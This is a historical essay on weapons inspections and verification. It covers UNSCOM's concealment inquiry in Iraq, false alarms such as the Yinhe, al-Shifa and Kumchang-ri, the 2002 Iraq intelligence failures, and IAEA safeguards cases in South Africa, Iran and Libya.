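Some equipment never reached the destruction sites. In July 1991 Izzadin al-Majid, a major in the Special Republican Guard, was ordered to hide missile tools and components at his villa near Baghdad. Soldiers collected them eight months later. Iraq said that the items came from a shipment of ten trucks sent to a dry riverbed north of Tikrit for demolition. UNSCOM checked aerial pictures from the month of the shipment and found more than 100 vehicles there. According to UNSCOM's account, reproduced in the James Martin Center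 for Nonproliferation Studies' *Iraq Concealment* (2008), it could not establish what they had carried. Iraq never explained the other 90 or so vehicles. No travel records turned up, and convoys under Special Security control could pass checkpoints without papers.

Iraq removed 197 pieces of glass production equipment from its main chemical weapons plant before inspectors arrived in 1991, and kept moving them around Baghdad in shipping containers until 1996. It also tracked the inspectors. UNSCOM thought Iraq's Special Security Organization had become good at predicting when and where they would go, so even an officially unannounced inspection might not be a surprise. Teams arrived to find files gone and computers wiped.

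### The search for the hiders

UNSCOM investigated the people who did the hiding. It interviewed guards and drivers, inspected the premises of the security services and had aircraft watch for vehicles leaving nearby buildings during inspections. It had good reason to think that some banned work was continuing, because in 1995 it had discovered that Iraq was importing missile gyroscopes and other guidance equipment, partly through Iraq's foreign intelligence service.

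The main difficulty was that the organisations suspected of concealment also protected Saddam Hussein. In March and June 1996 Iraqi troops held inspectors outside these organisations' sites. Ekeus then reached an agreement with Aziz that promised access while respecting Iraq's legitimate security concerns. According to the Washington Institute, an American think tank, Iraq continued to obstruct inspections afterwards. UNSCOM saw vehicles leaving guarded compounds during the delays and treated this as evidence of concealment. It may have been, but a security service would also move its files, and possibly the president, when foreign inspectors arrived.

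Iraqi officials complained that the inquiry was an excuse for spying. In January 1999 American newspapers reported that the US government had gathered intelligence for its own purposes through an UNSCOM operation that intercepted Iraqi communications. Butler denied letting the commission serve as a cover for spying. Even without such an arrangement, inspection would have been hard to separate from spying. UNSCOM needed to know how Iraq's security services communicated and moved around, and a government that wanted to overthrow Saddam Hussein would have wanted the same information. Iraq therefore had a reason to obstruct the inspectors whether or not it still had weapons.

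The dispute grew worse from October 1997, when Iraq announced new conditions on inspections. In July 1998, an inspector at Iraq's air force headquarters found a document recording how many "special" munitions Iraq had used in its war with Iran in the 1980s. Iraqi officials took it from the chief inspector and refused to return it, but team members had already noted some of the figures. These figures showed that Iraq had used about 6,000 fewer chemical bombs than it had declared, and its whole account of what remained in 1991 depended on the higher number.

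On 5 August 1998 Iraq stopped UNSCOM's disarmament inspections. Scott Ritter, an American inspector who had led much of the concealment inquiry, resigned later that month. In a summary published by the Washington Institute, Frey reports that Ritter objected to inconsistent support from his own government and to pressure to drop the inquiry. On 14 November, under threat of military action, Iraq promised to resume full cooperation. A month later Butler (1998), in *The Iraq Crisis*, was highly critical of how Iraq had kept that promise. The inspectors left, and American and British forces attacked Iraq for four days in December. IPS's *Disarmament Report Gives Push to Monitoring Work* (1999) reports that Iraq announced UNSCOM could not return.

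### What remained unaccounted for

UNSCOM had supervised the destruction of much of Iraq's arsenal, including Al Hakam in 1996. Its final report lists the gaps that remained, and the table gives the most important ones.

| | Iraq's account | What UNSCOM could not confirm |
|---|---|---|
| Imported missiles | 819, all used or destroyed | 2 missiles |
| Missiles made in Iraq | 7 destroyed in 1991 | All 7, because no remains turned up |
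| Conventional missile warheads | Destroyed secretly in 1991 | About 50 |
| Missile propellant | More than 500 tonnes destroyed | The whole amount, for lack of records |
| Chemical bombs | Used against Iran in the 1980s | About 6,000 |
| Shells filled with mustard agent | 550 lost after the 1991 war | All 550 |
| R-400 aerial bombs, for chemical or biological agents | More than 1,000 destroyed | About 500 |
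| VX nerve agent | 3.9 tonnes made, none put in weapons | Production in 1990 and use in warheads |
| Biological bombs and warheads | 157 bombs and 25 warheads destroyed | Numbers made, filled and destroyed |
| Growth media | Used, lost or destroyed | At least 2,160 kilograms |

The missile figures were the most reliable because the supplier had given UNSCOM serial numbers. Inspectors dug up engine fragments and matched them to the missiles Iraq said it had destroyed. But the Arms Control Association notes that UNMOVIC, the commission that later replaced UNSCOM, could not rule out that Iraq had kept some missiles.

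The chemical entries are harder to interpret. The 6,000 bombs are the difference between two sets of Iraqi figures, and nobody knew whether the missing bombs existed. Iraq argued that the mustard in the lost shells would have decayed, but in 1997 and 1998 inspectors recovered a dozen similar shells whose contents were still almost pure. Parliament of Australia's *The Material Balance of Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction* lists 1.5 tonnes of VX as unaccounted for. Laboratories had also found traces of VX breakdown products on pieces of the missile warheads, which contradicted Iraq's claim that it had never filled them with VX.

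UNSCOM refused to draw up an overall balance for biological weapons because it had a production report for only one year and otherwise had to rely on estimates by Iraqis whose honesty was in question. The 2,160 kilograms of growth media in the table is a minimum. It is the sum of the shortfalls in four types of media, after accepting many of Iraq's figures for what it had used. It includes about 700 kilograms that Iraq said thieves had taken from a school during the 1991 war. UNSCOM had reason to believe that the school had never held any media. A former member of the programme later told the Iraq Survey Group that roughly 550 kilograms of it had gone into anthrax production before the war. If so, Iraq had given a false account of those 550 kilograms, but they were already used up and were not in a hidden store.

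In August 1998 Iraq demanded that UNSCOM either show that it still had banned weapons or certify that it had none. UNSCOM replied, correctly, that the resolution required Iraq to provide a full account and that only Iraq had the information. Iraq's record gave the commission little reason to take its word, but Iraq may have been unable to prove some claims that were true. Investigators later found that it had destroyed its old stocks, and Iraq said it had kept no written or visual record of the secret destruction in 1991 because "it was not foreseen that Iraq needed to prove the destruction to anybody".

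## Suspected weapons that were not there, 1993–2004

Iraq destroyed most of its banned weapons in 1991 but could not prove it. In 2003 the United States and Britain invaded Iraq to remove weapons that no longer existed. The accusation against Iraq was the most harmful known false alarm, meaning an accusation of hidden weapons that later evidence did not support. In the ten years before the invasion, the US government made similar accusations about a Chinese ship, a Sudanese medicine factory and a North Korean tunnel.

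### The Yinhe

In July 1993 the container ship Yinhe left China for the Persian Gulf. US intelligence believed it was carrying two chemicals to Iran, thiodiglycol for mustard gas and thionyl chloride for nerve gas. China said the cargo bound for Iran was paper products, metals and machine parts. According to the Los Angeles Times' *No Chemicals on Chinese Vessel, State Dept. Says*, American officials first asked China privately to turn the ship around. In early August China made the dispute public and accused the Americans of bullying. American warships and aircraft tracked the Yinhe for weeks while diplomats looked for a Gulf state that would let it dock.

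The three governments eventually agreed that Saudi officials would lead a search at the port of Dammam, a plan described in the Los Angeles Times' *Saudis May Inspect Chinese Cargo Due in Iran* (1993). Chinese and Saudi inspectors searched all 600 containers, with Americans observing, and found neither chemical. On 4 September the State Department admitted this and called the inconvenience "unfortunate". China demanded an apology, but the statement did not contain one.

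Some American officials still believed the original tip. They thought the crew had unloaded the chemicals or thrown them overboard, and one pointed out that nobody can watch a ship every minute. Either was possible, but they offered no evidence, and no search of the ship could have disproved either.

Robert Gates, a former CIA director, feared that the embarrassment would make everyone "super-cautious". But such searches continued, and the following January inspectors found banned chemicals on another ship with cargo from China, possibly bound for Iraq, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Banned Chemicals Found on Ship With Cargo From China*.

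### The al-Shifa factory

On 7 August 1998 al-Qaeda bombed the US embassies in Kenya and Tanzania and killed 224 people. Thirteen days later American cruise missiles destroyed the al-Shifa pharmaceutical factory in Khartoum, Sudan, and killed a night watchman. US officials said that Osama bin Laden had a financial interest in the factory and that it was involved in making the nerve agent VX.

The chemical evidence was one soil sample, which an agent working for the CIA had collected near the factory months earlier. A laboratory reported that it contained EMPTA, a chemical used in one method of making VX. Officials first said that EMPTA had no commercial use. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons replied that it could have legitimate uses in small quantities. Some chemists asked whether the laboratory had mistaken a similar compound, such as a pesticide residue, for EMPTA.

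If the laboratory was right, the soil at that spot had contained some EMPTA. That result did not show that the factory had made the EMPTA, because someone could have stored or spilled it there. Outsiders would also have needed the chain of custody, the record of who held the sample between collection and analysis, to rule out error or tampering. The US government vouched for its agent but never published that record or the laboratory's report. The chemical weapons inspectorate in The Hague sends its own samples to at least two laboratories, along with control samples, so that a single error cannot decide a case.

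The evidence about who owned the factory was even weaker. US officials believed that bin Laden had invested in the Sudanese military's industrial company, and that this company was connected to the factory. They did not know that Salah Idris, a Sudanese-born businessman living in Saudi Arabia, had bought the factory that spring. After the strike, the US Treasury froze about $24 million of his money. Idris sued, and in May 1999 the government released the money but did not withdraw its suspicions.

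Other details weakened the government's case. Officials had said they knew of no medicines made at al-Shifa, but the plant was one of Sudan's main suppliers of medicine, and the UN had approved a contract for it to send veterinary medicine to Iraq. A British engineer who had helped build the factory said he had seen nothing suitable for weapons work. Thomas Tullius, a Boston University chemist hired by Idris's side, sampled the ruins and found no EMPTA. Before the strike, a National Security Council staff member had called the link to bin Laden "rather uncertain at this point" and asked for better intelligence.

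President Bill Clinton and his senior advisers stood by the decision. They argued that the soil test was sound, that Iraqi weapons scientists had been in contact with people at the factory, and that bin Laden was known to want chemical weapons. They also made the fair point that samples taken after an explosion and fire could not disprove the earlier sample. Their strongest argument was that nobody would have forgiven them if they had waited for proof and al-Qaeda had then used nerve gas. That was a reason to act on weak evidence, but it did not make the evidence stronger. In 2004 the 9/11 Commission reported that no independent evidence had emerged to support the CIA's assessment.

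Sudan asked the UN Security Council to send investigators, and the United States opposed the request. Independent sampling in the first weeks might have settled the chemical question. Sudan lost much of its supply of medicines. Some writers have claimed that thousands of people died as a result, but nobody has counted the deaths.

### The tunnel at Kumchang-ri

In the same month, the New York Times reported that US intelligence had detected a huge excavation inside a mountain at Kumchang-ri in North Korea. The site was about 40 kilometres from Yongbyon, the country's main nuclear centre. In 1994 North Korea had agreed to freeze its production of plutonium in return for fuel oil and two power reactors. Analysts suspected that it was building a secret reactor or a plant to separate plutonium at the site. They had seen the digging but no nuclear equipment.

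North Korea said the tunnels served a national security purpose unrelated to nuclear work, and at first demanded $300 million for a visit. After months of talks, it agreed in March 1999 to let Americans in. The United States denied paying for access but announced large donations of food at about the same time.

A US team spent several days at the site in May 1999 and found an unfinished complex of empty tunnels. The State Department concluded that it did not contain a reactor or a separation plant, and that its layout would not suit the kind North Korea had built before. A second visit a year later found no important change. North Korea had had nine months to remove equipment, but it would have struggled to disguise a chamber dug for a reactor. It never explained what the tunnels were for, but the Americans did not need to know, because they had only asked about a reactor and a separation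 plant, and neither could have fitted there. The visits revealed nothing about what North Korea might be doing elsewhere.

### Iraq: the tubes and the uranium

When UN inspectors left Iraq in December 1998, American intelligence agencies lost their main source of information about its weapons. The US Senate's intelligence committee later found that the agencies had no human source of their own inside Iraq's weapons programmes after that. In October 2002 the agencies nevertheless stated in a National Intelligence Estimate, a joint assessment for the government, that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme.

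The nuclear claim depended heavily on aluminium tubes that Iraq had been buying secretly. Officials in Jordan had seized some of them in 2001. The tubes were 81 millimetres across and 900 millimetres long. CIA analysts thought that Iraq wanted them for the spinning parts of centrifuges, because they were unusually strong, fell under nuclear export controls and seemed too precisely made for ordinary rockets. Centrifuge specialists at the US Department of Energy disagreed. They considered the tubes too narrow and thick-walled for a good centrifuge, and noted that they had the same dimensions as a rocket Iraq already made. The State Department's analysts agreed with the Energy Department.

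After the invasion, the American-led Iraq Survey Group (ISG) questioned the people who had ordered the tubes. ISG's *Nuclear* concludes that the Nasser-81 rocket was the best explanation for them. Iraq had begun to copy the rocket in the 1980s because the Italian originals cost too much. In 2000 a committee tightened the specifications to make the rocket more accurate.

This account did not fully explain why Iraq wanted such precise tubes. Old drawings showed that the rocket programme had managed with less precise ones, and in the months before the war it accepted poorer tubes made in Iraq while still trying to buy the better kind abroad. ISG attributed the demand for precision partly to bureaucratic momentum, since nobody wanted to reopen the specification. The witnesses had good reason to deny a nuclear purpose, but their technical argument was convincing. Mahdi Obeidi, who had run the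 old centrifuge programme, said Iraq had needed two and a half years just to understand a working European design, and that he would have hesitated "a million times" before changing its size. ISG found no sign that anyone had tried to design a centrifuge around the tubes.

The IAEA had reached much the same conclusion before the war. Its inspectors examined the rocket factory and its records, and in January 2003 the agency's head, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council that the tubes appeared to be for rockets. Iraq's explanation was true, but Iraq weakened its case that March by wrongly claiming, in a letter to the agency, that rockets made from its original tubes met the tighter standard.

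ElBaradei also reported that documents describing an Iraqi purchase of uranium from Niger were forgeries. ISG found no evidence that Iraq had looked for uranium abroad after 1991. In 2001 a Ugandan businessman offered uranium to the Iraqi embassy in Nairobi, which turned him down, citing the sanctions.

### Curveball and the mobile laboratories

The biological claim came mainly from an Iraqi engineer in Germany, codenamed Curveball. He told German intelligence in 2000 and 2001 that Iraq was making biological weapons in truck-mounted laboratories and that he had worked on them. The Germans gave the Americans about 100 reports but would not let them question him. Hansen (2011), in *Intelligence and Nuclear Proliferation*, uses the case to show the risk of relying on another country's informer, whose credibility the recipient cannot test. He cites former CIA director George Tenet's account that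 serious doubts about Curveball remained unresolved when Secretary of State Colin Powell used his story at the Security Council on 5 February 2003.

Satellite pictures could have exposed him earlier, because they showed a wall across the route he said the trucks used to enter and leave the site. Analysts suggested that Iraq had put up the wall to deceive them. Powell also cited other sources for the laboratories, including a defector whom the US Defense Intelligence Agency had already labelled a fabricator. That warning had not reached the people preparing the speech.

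After the invasion, American troops found two trailers fitted with tanks and pipes, and the CIA announced that they were mobile weapons plants. Iraqi staff said the trailers made hydrogen for weather balloons, which artillery units use to measure the wind. The Survey Group later judged that this was almost certainly true. CIA officers finally questioned Curveball in March 2004, and two months later the agency withdrew his reports. In 2011 he told the Guardian that he had invented his story to help bring down Saddam Hussein.

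### How missing records became hidden weapons

For chemical weapons and missiles, analysts relied heavily on items that UNSCOM could not account for. The October 2002 estimate said that gaps in Iraq's accounting suggested a secret force of up to a few dozen Scud-type missiles. Yet UNSCOM's final list included only nine missing missiles, two imported and seven made in Iraq. The estimate also put Iraq's stockpile of chemical agent at 100 to 500 tonnes, but said that the agencies had little specific information about it.

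Hans Blix, who had led the IAEA and now headed UNMOVIC, UNSCOM's successor, explained the error before the 2003 invasion. The air force document that Iraq had taken back from UNSCOM in 1998 recorded 13,000 chemical bombs dropped in the war with Iran, but Iraq had declared that it used 19,500. On 27 January 2003 Blix told the Security Council that the other 6,500 would have held about 1,000 tonnes of agent, which was now "unaccounted for". On 14 February he warned the Council that "one must not jump to the conclusion that they exist", but added that nobody could rule it out either. The 1,000-tonne figure came from a discrepancy between two Iraqi records, and nobody had seen the bombs. A state that scrapped undeclared AI chips without recording their serial numbers could later be suspected of still having them.

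Analysts supported the chemical claim with satellite pictures of tanker trucks at ammunition depots. They took the trucks for decontamination vehicles, which accompany chemical weapons, although ordinary water and fire trucks look similar. They also thought activity at the depots was increasing. In March 2005, the presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb pointed out that American satellites had started photographing the depots more often, so analysts would have seen more trucks even if activity had not changed.

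### What the inspectors reported in 2003

UN inspectors returned to Iraq on 27 November 2002 and carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites before they left on 18 March 2003. They had not visited 88 of the sites before. They found about a dozen empty chemical warheads, nuclear papers in a scientist's home, and missiles that exceeded the permitted range. Iraq began to destroy the missiles on 1 March.

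On 27 January Blix said that Iraq did not seem to have genuinely accepted the need to disarm. At a meeting on 7 March he reported better cooperation and said that his teams had found no evidence of mobile weapons laboratories or underground weapons plants. He thought the remaining tasks would take months. ElBaradei told the same meeting that the IAEA had found no evidence or plausible sign of a revived nuclear programme. The invasion began on 20 March.

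These reports were right, but they did not prove that Iraq had no weapons, and Blix never claimed that they did. The American and British governments blamed Iraq for every unanswered question, with some justification, since the Council's resolutions required Iraq to account for its weapons. But Iraq's failure to do so could at most show that it had broken its obligations, and the two governments treated it as proof that the weapons existed.

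### What the Iraq Survey Group found

David Kay, who had led the inspectors to the convoy of calutron parts in 1991, was the group's first leader. In January 2004 he testified that Iraq had destroyed its weapons. The Arms Control Association reported that his successor, Charles Duelfer, largely confirmed this in October with a much more detailed report. The table compares the October 2002 estimate with the group's conclusions, which come from the key findings published with *Regime Strategic Intent*.

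| | US estimate, October 2002 | Iraq Survey Group, 2004 |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear programme | Under reconstruction | Ended in 1991; the ability to restart it decayed afterwards |
| Chemical weapons | 100 to 500 tonnes of agent, much of it new | Undeclared stock destroyed in 1991; no credible sign of later production |
| Biological weapons | Active programme, larger than before 1991 | Weapons destroyed in 1991 and 1992; programme abandoned around 1995–1996 |
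| Scud-type missiles | Up to a few dozen | No evidence of any kept after 1991 |
| New missiles | Some exceeded the permitted range | Correct; Iraq also had designs for ranges of 400 to 1,000 kilometres |

Iraq had not been honest about everything. It never declared a set of laboratories where its secret service worked on poisons, one official had kept bacterial seed stocks until 2003, and Obeidi had kept centrifuge documents and components. The group also judged that Saddam wanted to rebuild his weapons once sanctions ended, though it found no written plan. It estimated that Iraq could have produced mustard agent in quantity within three to six months.

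Parts of the record remained incomplete. The group judged that Iraq had destroyed at least 132 of its 157 declared biological bombs, but found no trace of the other 25. It could not examine all of Iraq's enormous store of conventional munitions, looters had reached many sites first, and detainees feared prosecution. According to PBS (2004), Duelfer said the government had also been careful to avoid written records.

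The group did find a small number of old chemical munitions, and troops kept finding more. In 2014 the New York Times reported that American and American-trained Iraqi forces had found roughly 5,000 chemical warheads, shells and bombs between 2004 and 2011. Some injured the soldiers who handled them. All dated from before the 1991 war, and many were corroded and leaking. Iraq's claim to have nothing left was therefore wrong. But most of these munitions had been lost or discarded, and investigators found no sign that the government was keeping them as a reserve. They also did not come from the active programmes that the estimate had described.

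The suspected weapons were one of the reasons the United States and Britain gave for invading Iraq. More than 4,000 American troops and, by most counts, well over 100,000 Iraqi civilians died in the war.

### Two inquiries into the intelligence

The Senate committee reported in July 2004 that most of the estimate's key judgments either overstated the evidence or were not supported by it. It blamed a shared assumption that Iraq had weapons, which led analysts to read ambiguous signs as proof and ignore contrary ones. It also described "layering", in which analysts built new assessments on old ones without carrying over the doubts in the old ones.

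The Robb-Silberman commission wrote that the agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their judgments about Iraq's weapons. It put more emphasis on poor work with particular sources and objects. For example, it faulted army rocket experts for dismissing the explanation that the tubes were for rockets without properly comparing the tubes with similar rockets in other countries. It also described how analysts had gradually reversed the burden of proof, requiring evidence that Iraq had disarmed before they would doubt that it was armed.

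Both inquiries said they found no evidence that politicians pressured analysts into changing their conclusions. Critics replied that everyone knew which conclusions the White House wanted. Neither inquiry examined how officials used the intelligence in public. The Senate committee did so in a 2008 report, and found that officials' statements had often left out the agencies' doubts and disagreements.

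### Why true denials were hard to believe

It was reasonable for the analysts to start with this presumption, because they had missed Iraq's calutrons before 1991 and Iraq had then lied about its biological weapons for four years. Hansen notes that a state's past concealment is part of the context analysts need when evidence is thin. But a record of deception makes analysts more suspicious at the start, and it also makes an unsuccessful search less reassuring, because they would expect a skilled deceiver to keep its weapons hidden.

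Suppose an analyst is 90 per cent sure that a state has hidden weapons, and thinks that inspectors would miss them four times out of five. After a search that finds nothing, the analyst should still be 88 per cent sure. Another analyst, who starts at 30 per cent and expects inspectors to find hidden weapons half the time, should drop to 18 per cent after the same search. The first analyst is being rational but would need many more searches to change their mind. Some analysts of Iraq went further and counted the lack of evidence, and the wall at Curveball's site, as signs of how well Iraq was hiding its weapons, so no search could have changed their minds.

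Iraq also had other things to hide. Before inspections, its security services removed papers about Saddam, his family, prisoners and human rights abuses, and the arms industry concealed illegal purchases of conventional weapons. The army kept moving air defence equipment to protect it from bombing. To outsiders, all this looked as if Iraq was hiding banned weapons. Saddam also did not want Iran to know how weak he was, so he avoided saying too clearly that he had disarmed. His generals were surprised when he told them in December 2002 that they would have to fight without banned weapons. Even the minister in charge of the arms industry began to wonder if Saddam had hidden something, because the Americans seemed so certain.

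### Where access helped

The searches of the Yinhe and Kumchang-ri worked because each accusation named one place and something there too big to overlook. The accusation about al-Shifa was also specific, but the United States destroyed the factory before anyone could inspect it and then opposed an investigation. In Iraq, inspectors settled the specific claims by visiting the rocket factory and the sites that intelligence agencies named. They could not settle the general claim that Iraq had weapons somewhere, because finding nothing at one site did not rule out weapons at another.

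Duelfer called Iraq's decision to let inspectors back in a "key indicator" that it had no large stocks, according to PBS. The inference is reasonable, but it was weaker at the time because Iraq had also admitted inspectors in 1991 while hiding a great deal. In The Christian Science Monitor's *A final take on Iraqi WMD*, Jim Walsh, a security expert at Harvard, said that the inspections of the 1990s had "worked as well as you would have wanted them to work". Iraq had destroyed its stocks partly because it feared inspectors would find them, but it did so in secret, so the inspectors could not tell that they had succeeded.

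The Survey Group had over a year, control of the country and most of its former leaders in custody, and it still could not rule out a few forgotten weapons. Blix's inspectors could not have done better in the months he asked for. With that time they could have made a large stockpile look steadily less likely, but the governments that doubted Iraq had never said how much uncertainty they would accept.

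## Secret nuclear plants in Iran, Libya and Syria, 1993–2026

In February 2003, IAEA inspectors visited a uranium enrichment plant that Iran had been building in secret. That December, Libya admitted that it had been buying parts for an enrichment plant. In 2007, Israel bombed a reactor in Syria that the IAEA had not known about. All three states belonged to the NPT and had comprehensive safeguards agreements. By 2003, the IAEA had spent ten years trying to get better at finding undeclared plants.

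### New rules after Iraq

The IAEA had overlooked Iraq's calutrons because it inspected only what Iraq had declared. In *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a video series from the US national laboratory PNNL, practitioners trace the later reforms to the cases of Iraq, South Africa and North Korea. At the end of 1993 the agency began Programme 93+2, so named because its planners allowed two years for it. The IAEA divided the proposed measures by the legal authority they required. It could introduce environmental sampling, satellite pictures and earlier reports on new plants under its existing agreements, but states had to agree separately to wider reporting and access.

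The change in when states must report new plants later caused a long dispute with Iran. Under the old rule, a state normally had to describe a new plant only 180 days before nuclear material arrived there, so a state still on that rule could build an entire enrichment plant in secret without breaking its agreement. The new rule, modified Code 3.1, requires a state to describe a plant as soon as it decides to build it.

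In the mid-1990s inspectors began routinely taking swipe samples at enrichment plants and in the shielded rooms where staff handle spent fuel. The first samples from a plant serve as a baseline, and the state has to explain any particles in later samples that don't match it.

The agency's board approved the model text of the Additional Protocol in May 1997. IAEA's *Strengthening measures* lists what the protocol adds. A state that accepts it reports on its whole nuclear industry, from uranium mines to waste, and on related research and the manufacture and export of sensitive equipment. Inspectors can visit any building on a nuclear site at short notice, usually 24 hours, or two hours if they are already there. They can also take samples at places the state has not declared.

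These rights are much weaker than those the UN inspectors had in Iraq. Inspectors generally need a specific question to resolve before they can visit a place away from the declared sites, and the state may shield sensitive information during the visit. They need the board's approval to sample the air or soil over a wide area. The protocol largely leaves out weapons research that uses no nuclear material. Above all, it is voluntary, and Libya and Syria had not accepted it when outsiders discovered their programmes. Iran signed it in December 2003 but never ratified it. Iran applied it only from then until February 2006, and again under a later agreement until February 2021.

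### South Africa's finished programme

On 24 March 1993 President F. W. de Klerk told the South African parliament that the country had built and dismantled six nuclear weapons. IAEA inspectors had been working there since late 1991. In its first report to them, South Africa had listed its highly enriched uranium without saying what the uranium had been for. Its agreement with the IAEA allowed this, because it required South Africa to account only for the material it held, and by then the country no longer held any weapons.

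The inspectors had to find out whether South Africa had made more uranium than it listed. They could not observe a plant that had closed in 1990, but the amount of highly enriched uranium it had made follows from how much uranium went in and how much uranium-235 remained in the waste:

product = feed × (share of U-235 in feed − share in waste) ÷ (share in product − share in waste)

Suppose a plant has processed 100 tonnes of natural uranium, which is 0.711 per cent uranium-235, into uranium enriched to 90 per cent. The plant must have made about 458 kilograms if its waste contains 0.30 per cent uranium-235, but only about 347 kilograms if the waste contains 0.40 per cent. If a clerk wrote down 0.30 when the true figure was 0.40, more than 100 kilograms would seem to be missing, enough for about four first weapons. South Africa's waste records contained an error of this kind.

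After de Klerk's speech, the IAEA added nuclear weapons specialists to the team. South Africa had destroyed most of the weapons designs before the announcement but kept records of the uranium in each weapon and of its return to storage. The inspectors checked these records against the uranium stock, toured the former weapons buildings, and watched workers fill in the test shafts in the Kalahari desert. They had an advantage over later inspectors in Iran because the plant had stopped and the total amount of uranium could no longer change.

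### Natanz and the Kalaye workshop

On 14 August 2002 the National Council of Resistance of Iran, an exiled opposition group, announced in Washington that Iran was building secret nuclear sites at Natanz and Arak. It described Natanz as a fuel factory. In December the Institute for Science and International Security (ISIS), a private American research group, used commercial satellite images to identify Natanz as a probable centrifuge plant. It is not clear who gave the exiles their information, and Western intelligence agencies probably knew about Natanz already.

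When IAEA head Mohamed ElBaradei visited Natanz in February 2003, Iran had installed more than 100 of about 1,000 centrifuges planned for a pilot plant and was building underground halls for over 50,000 more. Iran argued that it had broken no rule, because it was still under the old reporting rule and had brought no nuclear material to the site. It was probably right on that point. It accepted the newer rule, modified Code 3.1, the same month.

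But Iranian officials also said they had developed the centrifuges from published information and computer simulations, without testing them with uranium. The agency's specialists did not believe anyone could get so far without tests. They asked about the Kalaye Electric Company, a former clock factory in Tehran where Iran admitted making centrifuge parts. Iran let inspectors into some of the buildings in March but did not let them take swipe samples until August, after workers had renovated the premises. The samples still contained particles of enriched uranium.

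The uranium accounts provided more evidence. In 1991 Iran had imported about 1.8 tonnes of natural uranium from China without reporting it. Some of this was uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges enrich, and 1.9 kilograms of the gas was missing. Iran first blamed leaking valves, but in October 2003 it admitted using the gas to test centrifuges at Kalaye between 1998 and 2002. Those tests were a clear violation, since a state must report nuclear material however small the amount. In November the agency concluded that Iran had been secretly working on centrifuges for 18 years.

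Some particles from Natanz and Kalaye were of highly enriched uranium, which suggested that Iran might already have made bomb material. Iran replied that the particles had arrived on imported second-hand centrifuge parts. This explanation was largely true, but it contradicted Iran's earlier claim that it had developed the centrifuges without foreign help. Pakistan gave the IAEA parts for comparison, and in 2005 the agency found that the results, on balance, supported a foreign origin for most of these particles. Sampling had exposed Iran's lie about where the centrifuges came from, but the particles alone could not show who had enriched the uranium.

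Iran said it had kept its programme secret because the United States had blocked its legal attempts to buy nuclear technology. American pressure did end several contracts, but this explains Iran's secrecy towards suppliers better than its false statements to inspectors.

### Fordow

On 21 September 2009 Iran told the IAEA that it was building a second enrichment plant. Four days later the leaders of the United States, Britain and France announced that their intelligence agencies had been watching the plant for years. Iran had probably learned before it told the IAEA that the plant had been discovered. The plant, Fordow, was inside a mountain near Qom and had room for about 3,000 centrifuges.

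Iran said it had decided on the site in 2007 so that enrichment could continue if someone bombed Natanz. It again cited the 180-day rule, since it had announced in March 2007 that it would no longer apply modified Code 3.1. The IAEA replied that a state cannot drop the code on its own. The agency also had satellite images showing construction at the site before 2007.

American officials argued that 3,000 centrifuges were too few to fuel a power station but enough to make material for about one weapon a year. However, a small plant could also serve as a reserve to keep the programme going after an attack. Iran had reason to fear bombing, as the strikes of 2025 showed, but it could have built a protected plant and declared it. The secrecy is difficult to reconcile with a purely civilian purpose, but the building alone did not prove that Iran planned to make weapons there.

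### The archive and the later traces

In December 2015 the IAEA reported that Iran had run a coordinated effort relevant to making a nuclear bomb until the end of 2003, and that the agency had no credible sign of such work after 2009. The agency's board then closed its inquiry as part of a wider agreement under which Iran limited its enrichment in exchange for relief from sanctions.

On the night of 31 January 2018, Israeli agents broke into a warehouse in southern Tehran and took about half a tonne of papers and disks. In April Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, presented them as the archive of Amad, a programme to build five nuclear warheads. Iran called the documents fabrications. Israel had an interest in how people read them, and it chose which ones to publish. But outside experts who saw parts of the archive thought it was genuine, and inspectors could check some of it themselves.

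In a September 2018 speech, Netanyahu named one place, a compound at Turquzabad in Tehran. Satellite images showed that people had already been removing containers from it. Inspectors took samples there in February 2019 and found processed uranium. After months of refusals, Iran let inspectors into two more places in 2020, near Varamin and Marivan, and they found traces of processed uranium there too. At a fourth, Lavisan-Shian, Iran had torn down the buildings and removed soil years earlier.

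Iran suggested that saboteurs might have left the particles, but gave the agency no evidence. On 31 May 2025 the IAEA issued a full assessment, which linked some of the sites to work before 2003. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report on Iran Is Cause for Concern* describes the case that Iran broke its safeguards obligations as clear and compelling. The traces showed that Iran's declarations had been incomplete, but because they were more than 15 years old, they could not show that Iran was still working on a bomb. The agency also could not say what had happened to the material and contaminated equipment once at the sites. On 12 June the board found Iran in non-compliance.

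Iran still disputes the finding. According to Tabnak, an Iranian news site that summarized the IAEA's latest report, Director General Rafael Grossi told Iran in October 2026 that the recent resolutions concerned possible undeclared material the agency had identified since 2020, and did not reopen the questions settled in 2015.

### Libya and the Khan network

Libya had far fewer engineers than Iran and tried to buy a complete enrichment plant. Its main supplier was Abdul Qadeer Khan, a metallurgist who had led Pakistan's enrichment programme and also sold centrifuge technology to Iran and North Korea. Beginning in 1997, his network sent Libya 20 assembled centrifuges and parts for about 200 more. In 2000 Libya ordered 10,000 centrifuges of a better model. The network also supplied uranium hexafluoride and drawings of a nuclear weapon.

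Khan's partners spread the work among workshops in several countries and shipped many of the parts through Dubai. A factory in Malaysia made precision components under a contract that described them as oil and gas parts. The description gave the supplier cover, and the workers did not need to know what the parts were for. Libya needed few large buildings, and IAEA inspectors visited its declared research centre at Tajura but missed the whole purchase.

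But Libya depended on many people it did not control. American and British intelligence had penetrated the network by 2003. In October they had the BBC China, a German-owned ship bound for Libya, diverted to the Italian port of Taranto. Five of its containers held centrifuge parts from the Malaysian factory.

Libya was already negotiating before the interception. Its envoys had approached Britain in March, shortly before the invasion of Iraq, offering talks about banned weapons in the hope of ending Libya's isolation and American sanctions. Libya had not yet let British and American experts see its nuclear sites, and the interception probably made it harder to admit to its chemical weapons while keeping its nuclear purchases secret. On 19 December 2003 Libya announced that it would give up both programmes.

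Inspectors found a less advanced program than the orders suggested. Libya had assembled a few small groups of centrifuges, and the large order lacked most of the rotors, the fast-spinning parts that are hardest to make. In January 2004 an American aircraft flew the weapon drawings and the most sensitive equipment out of the country. Libya's disclosure also helped inspectors in Iran. Iran had promised a complete account of its centrifuge work in October 2003 but left out drawings of the better model, which it had also received through the network. The IAEA confronted Iran about them early in 2004, after seeing the same design in Libya.

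### The reactor at Al Kibar

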